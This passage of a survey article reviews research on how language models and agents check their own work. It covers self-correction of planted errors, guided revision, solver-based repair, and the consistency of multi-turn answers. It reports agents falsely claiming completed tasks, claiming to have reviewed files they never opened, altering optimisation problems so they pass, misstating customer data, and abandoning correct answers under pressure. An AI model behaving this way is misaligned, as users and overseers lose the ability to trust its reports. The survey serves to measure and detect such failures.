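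Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the data rarely includes a mistake followed by its correction. In five common datasets for training chat models, the median example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of the examples were mathematical, but two of the three test sets are, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correction.

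This experiment also shows why testers should report both accuracies along with the blind spot. On GSM8K-SC, training raised the model's accuracy on errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 36.3% but lowered its accuracy on errors in the user's message from about 65% to 56%. Most of the reduction in the blind spot came from better self-correction, but part of it came from the model getting worse at correcting users.

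Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found less of a problem. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they altered the reasoning of several models with downloadable weights and found robust self-correction, even in models not specially trained for long reasoning. The position of the error may explain some of the difference in results. In SCLI5 the planted text is already a complete answer, so the model can stop there, whereas a model in the middle of its reasoning has to keep writing and may encounter the inconsistency.

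### Why planted errors and natural errors give different results

Researchers can plant the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply. If the model corrects it only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Errors the model made itself don't allow this comparison, because researchers collect them from finished answers in which the model left them uncorrected. The model's accuracy on errors in its own reply is then zero, and the formula gives a blind spot of 100% whenever the model can correct even one of them in the user's message.

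A tester can still present these errors to the model as the user's and measure how many it catches. Tsui tried this with three small models, using between 76 and 274 errors per model and source, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. The rest are ambiguous, because a model may have lacked the knowledge or may have had it and failed to use it in both settings.

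The low figures make sense because models tend to make mistakes on questions that are too hard for them. When Tsui left out the competition problems from one source, the models caught 10.5% to 12.5% of the errors. Planted errors are often in questions that the model can answer easily. The 64.5% blind spot is therefore good evidence that the position of an error affects whether a model corrects it, but it doesn't estimate how many everyday mistakes a model could fix by looking again. To estimate that, a tester needs the model's own answers, right and wrong, in the proportions in which they occur.

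### What has changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, do much better on the older tests. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran several of them on BIG-Bench Mistake. OpenAI's o3 located between 64% and 92% of the errors, depending on the task, against 17% to 62% for GPT-4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, whose scores come from a single question about the whole solution. When Tyen and colleagues had it reason about each step, it reached 91% on one task, about the same as o3. One reasoning model, based on Llama 70B, did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction, scoring 25% against 41%.

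The blind spot has also shrunk in reasoning models. Tsui found that it was small and sometimes negative, meaning that the model corrected slightly more errors in its own reply than in the user's message. Users can switch reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models, which allows a direct comparison. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on.

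von Recum and colleagues tested recovery in the middle of the reasoning itself. They took 600 competition problems that all nine of their models could solve, cut each model's reasoning at five points and inserted a disturbance, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. They then had the model finish the problem eight times, and counted it as robust if most attempts were right. The models nearly always recovered, though smaller models and early disturbances caused more failures. Recovery was expensive, since some disturbances more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Surprisingly, rewording the reasoning without changing its content also did harm. The rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models then corrected themselves less.

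These successes are on problems that the models could already solve, with errors that someone else wrote. *FoE* (2026) examined the errors that reasoning models make themselves and found that reflection removes only a very small share of them. In what it calls fake correction, the model rewords a step and then continues with the same faulty logic. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive correction, where the model rechecks a step without any visible sign of error. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models but appeared consistently in reasoning models. Proactive correction matters because some errors, such as a misread question, may never produce a contradiction.

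Training a model to reason doesn't always remove the effect of authorship either. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested this by changing the label that shows a model where a piece of text came from. With reasoning on, Qwen3-30B flagged 53.3% of errors under the usual label and about 83% under one that presented the text as coming from memory. The change made no difference to gpt-oss-20b, which already flagged 76.7%.

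*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) observes that asking a reasoning model to revise its answer tests the value of one more review after the model has deliberated. A small gain may mean that the model is bad at checking its work, or that it had already fixed whatever it could.

### Telling the model what is missing

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares unaided and guided revision. The benchmark has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. A judge (GPT-4.1) answers these questions, and the model passes only if its answer satisfies every item. The model can then revise its answer up to four times. In the unaided setting it gets no feedback and decides when to stop, while in the guided setting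 it gets feedback on which items it failed.

| Model | First answer | After unaided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 percentage points without help. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning in later rounds than in the first, and in one example it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent. When Lee and colleagues told models about only half the checklist, the models fixed those items and made little progress on the others. The researchers conclude, much as Tyen and colleagues did in 2023, that models can repair their answers but have trouble identifying what to fix.

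I'd put it more cautiously.

The guidance also reveals the marking criteria, which the question may not contain. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without identifying the items it had failed, its pass rate after revision rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. A model that revises without the checklist may therefore miss the same points because it doesn't know the criteria, even if it has overlooked no error. Experts judged 3.9% of a sample of checklist items inappropriate. If such items are spread at random, about a third of the problems contain at least one, and a model has little chance of guessing it without guidance.

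The pass rates also show only the net change. A gain of two points could mean that revision fixed 20 answers and broke none, or that it fixed 60 and broke 40.

### Repair with a solver's feedback

Feedback from a checker avoids some of these problems because it is based on a fact about the work, not an examiner's preferences. *ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) uses optimization models, which are sets of constraints with a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the cost of a delivery schedule. The researchers planted faults in working models so that the constraints could not all be satisfied. In one example, the minimum requirements add up to 110 units but the capacity is 100. A solver reports that no solution exists and names a smallest set of conflicting constraints. The language model then edits the constraints and the solver runs again, until a solution exists or the language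 model runs out of steps.

Because the solver detects errors, the benchmark can score the model's other abilities separately. The recovery rate is the share of problems that the model makes solvable within five repair steps. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of the conflicting constraints that the model identifies. A third score measures whether the repaired version keeps the original objective value.

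OpenAI's o4-mini recovered 86.2% of the problems with a diagnostic accuracy of 47.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 70.7% with a diagnostic accuracy of only 19.2%. Many repairs therefore succeeded without a full diagnosis. A small model that Ao and colleagues trained on this task did best, recovering 95.3% with a diagnostic accuracy of 62.4%. A model that flagged every constraint would score 100% on diagnostic accuracy, so the researchers track wrongly flagged constraints separately.

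A related test showed why the third score is essential. In it, models rewrote the whole program instead of editing single constraints. GPT-5.4's version was solvable in 90% of cases, but only 28.2% had the correct objective. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 85% and 22.4%. These models had made the programs solvable by changing the problem. A tester who gives a model feedback from a checker therefore needs a second check, hidden from the model, to detect changes to anything the repair was supposed to leave alone.

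Even precise feedback helps only if the model acts on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that checks whether the web links in their answers work. GPT-5.1 ended with 0.6% dead links. The smaller GPT-5-nano ended with 7.5% because it called the tool and then proposed the same dead links again, in some cases over as many as 14 rounds. Counting tool calls would not have detected this failure.

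Models can also write their own checks, and a passing result looks like outside feedback. *VERAS* (2026) describes a model that wrote one program to schedule surgeries and another to verify the schedule. Neither program accounted for equipment shared between operating rooms, so a schedule passed verification even though it assigned the same unit to two overlapping operations. An independent evaluation found the conflict. When a model's check repeats its misreading of the task, a tester should count the result as unaided review.

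## Comparing what an agent did with what it reports

A self-audit usually ends in a report, such as "I have changed your booking" or "all tests pass". When an agent uses tools, a tester can check its report against the log of tool calls and the state of the environment afterwards.

Much of the research on such reports uses tau-bench and its successor tau2-bench, which simulate customer service. One language model plays a customer with a request, such as canceling a flight or returning a purchase. The agent under test talks to the customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. tau-bench covers an airline and a shop, and tau2-bench adds a telecom company, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. In tau2-bench, a run scores 1 if the final database and the agent's communication match a hand-written reference, and 0 otherwise (Sharma,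 Barke and Zorn, 2026, *Willful Disobedience*).

A false success is a failed task that the agent reports as completed. For example, an agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no refund. A corrupt success is a task scored as successful even though the agent broke a required rule or misinformed the user. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which the agent had to deliver audio clips. Both agents tried a delivery route before getting permission, and the tool rejected both attempts. One agent apologised, while the other told the user that it had delivered the clips by that route. Both received full marks because the scoring program checked only the final state.

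No run can be both a false success and a corrupt success, since the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The two rates can't be added because the corrupt success rate is a share of passed tasks and the false success rate is a share of failed ones. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 60, and claims completion in 18 of the 40 it fails. Its corrupt success rate is 15/60 = 25% and its false success rate is 18/40 = 45%. In total, 33 of the 100 customers dealt with an agent that broke a rule while completing the task or falsely claimed to have completed it. An audit of only the failed runs would miss the 15 corrupt successes, and one of only the successful runs would miss the 18 false successes.

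### Failed tasks that agents report as done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures false success in 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight families of models. It sorts the 1,730 failures by checking each closing message against two lists of phrases. A failure counts as a false success if the message contains a phrase of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and no phrase of failure or handover, such as "unable". It counts as an honest failure if the reverse is true, and as unclear if the message contains both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels matched this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

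| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures, but a customer who reads "your refund is on its way" needs to know how often such a message is false. If every successful airline and retail run also ended with a claim of completion, about 12% of the claims in those two domains were false.

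The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but it tended to argue that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and shopping. Some of these agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so their language doesn't need interpreting. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because all the AppWorld models are older, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and Advani left out 3,120 runs that ended without any entry. The rate of false "success" entries was highest on the easiest tasks, where agents often claimed completion after very few calls. Typically,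 they had read data from the apps without changing anything.

The 3% in telecom is the most encouraging result. Advani suggests that agents make fewer false claims when a second party can verify the state, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain and 15 false successes. Telecom also differs in that 20 of its tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a human, according to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026). Advani's method counts a closing message that mentions a transfer as honest, so these tasks may lower the rate even if verification has no effect.

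### Checks that are weaker than the task

An agent can also check its work and still report a false success if the check is too weak. In *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents received a research paper, its code and an empty virtual machine, and had to install everything needed to run one of the paper's experiments. A hidden checker then ran a short version of that experiment. The five models tested each passed between 7.8% and 51.0% of the 51 tasks, with 181 failures in total.

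In 102 of these failures, the agent stopped on its own instead of running out of time or steps. It had to leave a summary of its work, which reported success in 60 cases and partial success in another 32. A report of partial success was usually a fair warning of failure, since only one of the 33 agents that stopped with such a report had passed.

One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's code library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The hidden checker ran the paper's fine-tuning script, which crashed because a required software package was missing. The agent's test never used that package. For three of the five models, every failure of this kind followed a meaningful test that was weaker than the real one or aimed at the wrong target.

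Other tests have found the same weakness. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), agents working across several devices often confirmed that a file existed without checking its contents. *RUIBench* (2026) reports that agents controlling robots claim to have finished the task in most of their failed attempts.

In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) compared agents' claims of success with manually verified results on 35 tasks. Each task required an agent to install a program that looks for bugs and run it on a real project. Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose coding agent, claimed success on every task with both models listed here. Reviewers confirmed 57% of the tasks when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 9% when it ran on GPT-5-nano.

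Bouzenia and colleagues built an agent that must submit evidence before finishing. A second call to the same model inspects the output files and sends the agent back to work if they are inadequate. In a single trial, the agent claimed a 97% success rate and achieved 89% with this inspection, against 77% and 69% without it. The inspection raised the actual success rate by 20 percentage points but left the gap between claims and results at eight, so it seems to have helped mainly by making the agent keep working.

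Agents can also wrongly report failure. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent obtained the correct three warnings about a project, then misread an outdated status message and concluded that its environment had failed. A tester who counts only false claims of success will miss such cases, and may reward a model for reporting failure whenever it is unsure.

### Successful runs that break the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) introduces Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method for finding corrupt successes. It divides an agent's actions into reads, which retrieve information, writes, which change the database, and communications, which are messages to the customer. A judge then compares these actions with the company policy, the tool outputs and one another.

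In one example, a customer asks to move a flight to March 7. The policy makes changes free within 24 hours and charges $50 after that. The agent reads the booking, which is a $200 flight to Los Angeles on March 5, and tells the customer the details and the $50 fee. Once the customer agrees, the agent updates the booking and confirms the change. It could break each of the four main checks as follows:

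| Check | What the judge compares | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | The agent changes the booking before the customer agrees |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with its text | It tells the customer that all changes are free |
| Execution consistency | Statements about actions with the log | It confirms the change but never updates the booking |
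| Data faithfulness | Statements about data with tool outputs | It quotes a fare of $150 |

Each check is worth 1 if the whole run satisfies it and 0 if any step breaks it. Cao and colleagues add two more checks, on whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question. They then multiply the benchmark's score by all six:

Gated success = benchmark success × check 1 × check 2 × … × check 6

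A success that fails one check therefore counts as a failure, whatever its other results. Cao and colleagues applied this rule to three models on tau-bench, with four attempts per task. In the table, pass^4 is the probability that all four attempts succeed, and the corrupt share is the percentage of successes that failed a check.

| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
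|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and no model completed more than 24% of the tasks properly on all four attempts. The gate also changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary score but did worse on the gated one.

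Some of these violations could do harm. In one run, a customer with regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as regular, but described her as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human employee, who might then have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The run still scored 1, because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked her up and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m., when it actually left at 11 p.m.

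GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. This shows that GPT-5 rarely marked a run as corrupt by mistake, but not how many violations it missed. If it was more likely to miss its own violations than those of other models, the review would not have detected this, and GPT-5's low share of corrupt runs would be partly due to that bias. Using a second judge from another developer, or manually reviewing some runs that GPT-5 had approved, would help settle this. Cao and colleagues also found a few cases where the apparent violation was caused by flaws in the benchmark rather than by the agent.

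### How many violations matter

Sharma and colleagues found an even higher figure with AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each trace against them. They ran it on tau2-bench traces from three older models. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one rule violation.

Many of the violations were minor. The most common was sending the customer a message together with a tool call, which the instructions forbid. This accounted for 449 of the 723 instances that Sharma and colleagues report across all 140 Claude runs, including those that failed. In another 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, in one case correctly adding $248 and $259 to get $507. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the 58 perfect runs, so the number with a more serious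 violation could be far below 48.

AgentPex also predicts which tool calls a task will need and penalises departures from this plan. In the paper's main example, Claude cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked, but lost marks for not retrieving the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Checking again is sensible when a tool can fail without reporting an error. However, the predicted plan is a reference path, so it has the same weakness as the solution milestones described earlier.

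Adding up violations of such different severity can make the safer agent look worse. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best average score for following the required workflow (80.6 out of 100, against 59.2 for Claude), partly because it never combined messages with tool calls. But it was also the only model to change customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times. Most companies would probably accept hundreds of badly timed messages to prevent one unverified account change.

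Procedure-Aware Evaluation has the same problem, because its gate voids a success for any violation, however minor. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by operational risk. A simpler remedy is for the tester to decide before the test which rules protect the user's money, safety, privacy or understanding, and to void a success only when the agent breaks one of them. The tester can report other breaches separately.

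### Claims about the work itself

A false statement by an agent about its own work should count as a serious violation, because people use such statements to decide what to check. A program can often test these statements against the log of what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. A program searched the tool outputs for lines that appear in only one file, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one such line from it. This rule is generous, since the agent could have read one line and skipped the rest.

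Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge compared the final report with the list of unopened files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Together, these misleading reports made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews (the figures are rounded), ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate work to other agents, the reviews became more complete, but the reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest.

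Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review had gaps. False claims do harm by giving the user no reason to look again. They didn't cause the missed defects, since agents rarely report a defect they haven't read.

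These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. The researchers made the file collections large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural sample, comparing 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

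Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims by agents that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what it had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place. The tests and the upload had both happened, so a tester who checked only that would have accepted the report. An audit has to establish that the evidence concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim. The collection contains only errors that users noticed, so it may underrepresent those that are harder to spot.

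Language models can automate this kind of audit to a useful degree. They did badly at detecting false success when Advani asked them whether a whole run had succeeded. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-6 Astra extract each claim from a report and compare it with the record, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same model only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them.

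### Reports while the work is under way

Some agent frameworks use a model's own progress reports to decide whether to continue, so a wrong report in the middle of a task can matter as much as one at the end. Wang, Wang and Wu tested these reports by adding an instruction to tau2-bench. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels, indicating that it was gathering information, was ready to act, had acted but not finished, or had finished. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and examined its state. They accepted either of the first two labels before the agent had changed anything, because the environment's state is the same in both cases.

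Several models reported their progress accurately at the start and end of telecom tasks but not in between. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label at least 90% of the time before acting and at least 87% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time midway. Most of the wrong labels described a stage the agent had already passed, so these models understated their progress. One GPT-5.5 run completed its task even though both of its midway reports were wrong.

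Newer models had the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra was right every time midway through a task but only 48% of the time after finishing, when it often still reported unfinished work. Some of these errors may come from how the benchmark defines "finished". When the task is to transfer the customer to a human, the benchmark counts it as finished after the transfer, but it could reasonably be called unfinished because the customer's problem remains unsolved.

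GPT-6 Astra wrapped its messages in extra formatting that the scoring program rejected, so its accuracy under the strict rules was 0% at every stage. The figures above come from a second analysis that removed this formatting. A tester should report both results, because software that reads the labels needs the right format, but a zero caused by formatting doesn't show whether the model can track its progress.

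Wang, Wang and Wu also used scripted conversations to test what makes models claim completion too early. In one experiment, they took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task was no closer to completion, but the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have been reporting that their own part was finished. An instruction to report progress should therefore specify whether "finished" refers to the agent's part or the user's whole request.

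## Testing whether answers stay consistent with earlier turns

In a long conversation, a model has to stay consistent with what the user said earlier and with its own previous answers. A test with a single question can't measure this, so researchers have spread one task over several messages, used a solver to check every answer in a conversation, and disputed correct answers to see whether the model abandons them.

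### The same information at once or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. In an example from the 2025 preprint, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. The split version begins with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before it receives the message about the melting will say three.

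A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per message. Whenever the tested model gives a full answer, the system grades it, and the conversation's score is the best grade. This scoring favors the split version, since the model can guess several times.

Laban and colleagues compared these conversations with two controls. In one, the model got the original instruction in a single message. In the other, it got all the shards as a list, to check whether cutting and rewording the instruction had lost information. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models scored 95% as well with the list as with the original, but 39% lower in the split conversations. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several messages.

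The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it. For the ten scores on one instruction:

Aptitude = 90th percentile

Unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model always solves ten instructions when it gets each one whole, but averages 60% when they are split across turns. If it always solves the same six and never the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves each of the ten in six runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. The actual results were closer to the second case, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability rising by 112%.

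These measures are coarse because four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that succeeds twice gets the same aptitude and unreliability scores as one that succeeds eight times. High aptitude on these tasks means only that the model sometimes succeeds, so testers should also report the average.

Because cutting an instruction into single facts may seem artificial, Laban and colleagues also took 31 instructions with eight shards each and grouped the shards into one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45 and then to 56. They conclude that any split makes models unreliable and that the number of messages matters little, though GPT-4o's results suggest that it matters somewhat. They also caution that these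 instructions were more complex than average, which may explain why unreliability rose so much with only two messages.

Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% in split conversations. It averaged 76.6% when a final message told it that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every shard again, but 90.9% when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. Since the model had all the information in both cases, its own earlier attempts probably lowered its score.

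### Newer models and better controls

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training can reduce the loss much further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in split conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by training the model to wait to answer until it had enough information.

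Reasoning may also help more than it used to. In the original experiment, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. But in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a different test of long conversations, turning reasoning on raised scores by 7 to 14 percentage points in all five model families that have the option.

The choice of control can determine whether the split test shows a loss or a gain. *SCB* (2026) ran the test on speech models, and GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% in split conversations, 5 points below its score on the joined shards but 6.6 points above its score on the original instruction.

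A decline in scores across turns is hard to interpret without a control that uses the same task. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the two scores come from different requests. The judge also doesn't see tool results from earlier turns, so it may penalise a model for correctly reusing something the model had already looked up.

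The split instructions also need checking. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels each point in a split conversation according to whether the user has supplied enough information for an answer. Eight people audited its 504 conversations and found that some lists of required facts included facts that only confirmed a default, so a model could reasonably have answered without them. After repairs, 423 conversations remained.

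### Checking every answer with a solver

Comparing scores shows how much a model loses, but not which of the user's earlier statements it failed to respect. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) introduces DRIFT-Bench, which checks each answer against everything the user has said so far.

Kawada generated 1,020 problems with a program and used 816 of them for the test. Each problem involves scheduling events, seating people at a table, or matching four people with colors, pets and professions. A problem has four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three constraints. Before accepting new constraints, the program uses a solver called Z3 to test whether any assignment satisfies them together with all the earlier ones. If none does, the program draws new constraints, so every problem has a solution at every turn.

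After each turn, the model has to return a complete assignment, such as a time for every event. Let Aₜ be the assignment after turn t, and C₁:ₜ all the constraints from turns 1 to t. Then:

Correct = Parse ∧ Complete ∧ Satisfies(Aₜ, C₁:ₜ)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the answer must be in the right format, be complete and satisfy every constraint. To check the last condition, the solver adds the assignment to the constraints and tests whether they can all hold together. Any valid assignment counts as correct, because there is no stored answer to match.

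The system also keeps a running record of constraints, Lₜ, which Kawada calls the ledger. After each turn, a language model extracts the new constraints from the user's message and the tested model's response, and the system adds them to the record. Two kinds of failure are then possible:

Contradiction: no assignment satisfies Lₜ

Drift: some assignment satisfies Lₜ, but Aₜ does not

In an invented example, a user wants to schedule four meetings (budget, design, hiring and sales) in five hourly slots, one meeting per slot.

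| Turn | New constraint | Model's answer | Can the record be satisfied? | Does the answer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budget is not in slot 2 | Budget 1, design 2, hiring 3, sales 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Design comes before hiring | Budget 1, design 2, hiring 3, sales 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Sales is in slot 1 | Sales 1, budget 3, design 4, hiring 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Hiring is in slot 3 | Sales 1, hiring 3, budget 4, design 5 | Yes | No |

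The answer at turn 4 respects the new constraint but puts design after hiring, which breaks the constraint from turn 2. The record is still consistent, because the model could have met every constraint by putting sales in slot 1, design in 2, hiring in 3 and budget in either 4 or 5. A system that checked only the record would miss this error, which is an example of drift.

If the user then asked for design in slot 4, the record would contain a contradiction, since hiring is in slot 3 and design must come before hiring. DRIFT-Bench never includes such a request, because the generator would reject it.

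### What Kawada found

Kawada tested four models with downloadable weights. The table shows the share of turns each model got right when it answered directly, when it was also given the record, and when it could try up to twice to repair a faulty answer.

| Model | Direct | With record | With repair | Errors left after repair | Share that are drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 3,970 | 100.0% |
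| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% | 3,504 | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% | 1,775 | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% | 2,117 | 99.9% |

The effects of showing the record were mixed, but repair helped every model. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten.

Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves after repair but still forget what the user said. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because an answer at turn ten has to satisfy the constraints from all ten turns. If the model had an independent 93% chance of satisfying each turn's constraints, it would satisfy all of them 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). So most of the fall could occur even if the model handled old constraints as well as new ones.

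The high share of drift is also partly a result of the design. The user's constraints never conflict, so the record can become contradictory only if the extraction goes wrong, for instance by recording part of the model's answer as a request. Contradictory records were rare even before repair. Counting every attempt, the solver found between one and four for each of three models and 212 for Qwen3-32B. For every model, it found thousands of answers that broke a consistent record. The repair messages were also less helpful for drift, because they reported a conflict without listing the constraints the answer broke. When the record was contradictory, they listed the conflicting constraints.

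Drift does not always involve forgetting. In one seating problem, Qwen3-8B moved Karen to seat 4 three turns after the user had put her in seat 3, which could be forgetting. But two turns before that move, it had put Charlie next to Frank in its direct reply to the user's instruction to keep them apart. Both count as drift. A forked probe, which asks the model what the constraint was in a copy of the conversation, can help distinguish them.

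Some of the errors may occur because the puzzles are hard. With repair, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of scheduling turns right but only 36.3% of seating turns. The controls in the split-instruction test give the model all the constraints in a single opening message. None of Kawada's methods does this, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from spreading the constraints over several turns.

The published transcripts also raise doubts about the grading. One constraint requires Finley's pet to come before Drew's, and the benchmark rejects a bird for Finley and a dog for Drew because it uses the order cat, dog, bird, fish. That answer would be correct in alphabetical order, so the prompt needs to state the intended order. Another transcript wrongly describes seats 1 and 5 at a round table for seven as adjacent.

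The four models come from only two families, and none is among the strongest current ones, so the accuracy figures probably understate what newer models can do. The puzzles also state every constraint in a form a solver can check, and the constraints never change. Kawada expects drift to dominate in ordinary conversation too, where users often leave constraints implicit, but the experiments don't test this.

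### Disputing a correct answer

A user can also pressure a model to abandon a correct answer. The 2023 *FlipFlop* experiment tested this by replying "Are you sure?" to models' answers. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), the models changed 46% of their answers on average, across ten models and seven tasks.

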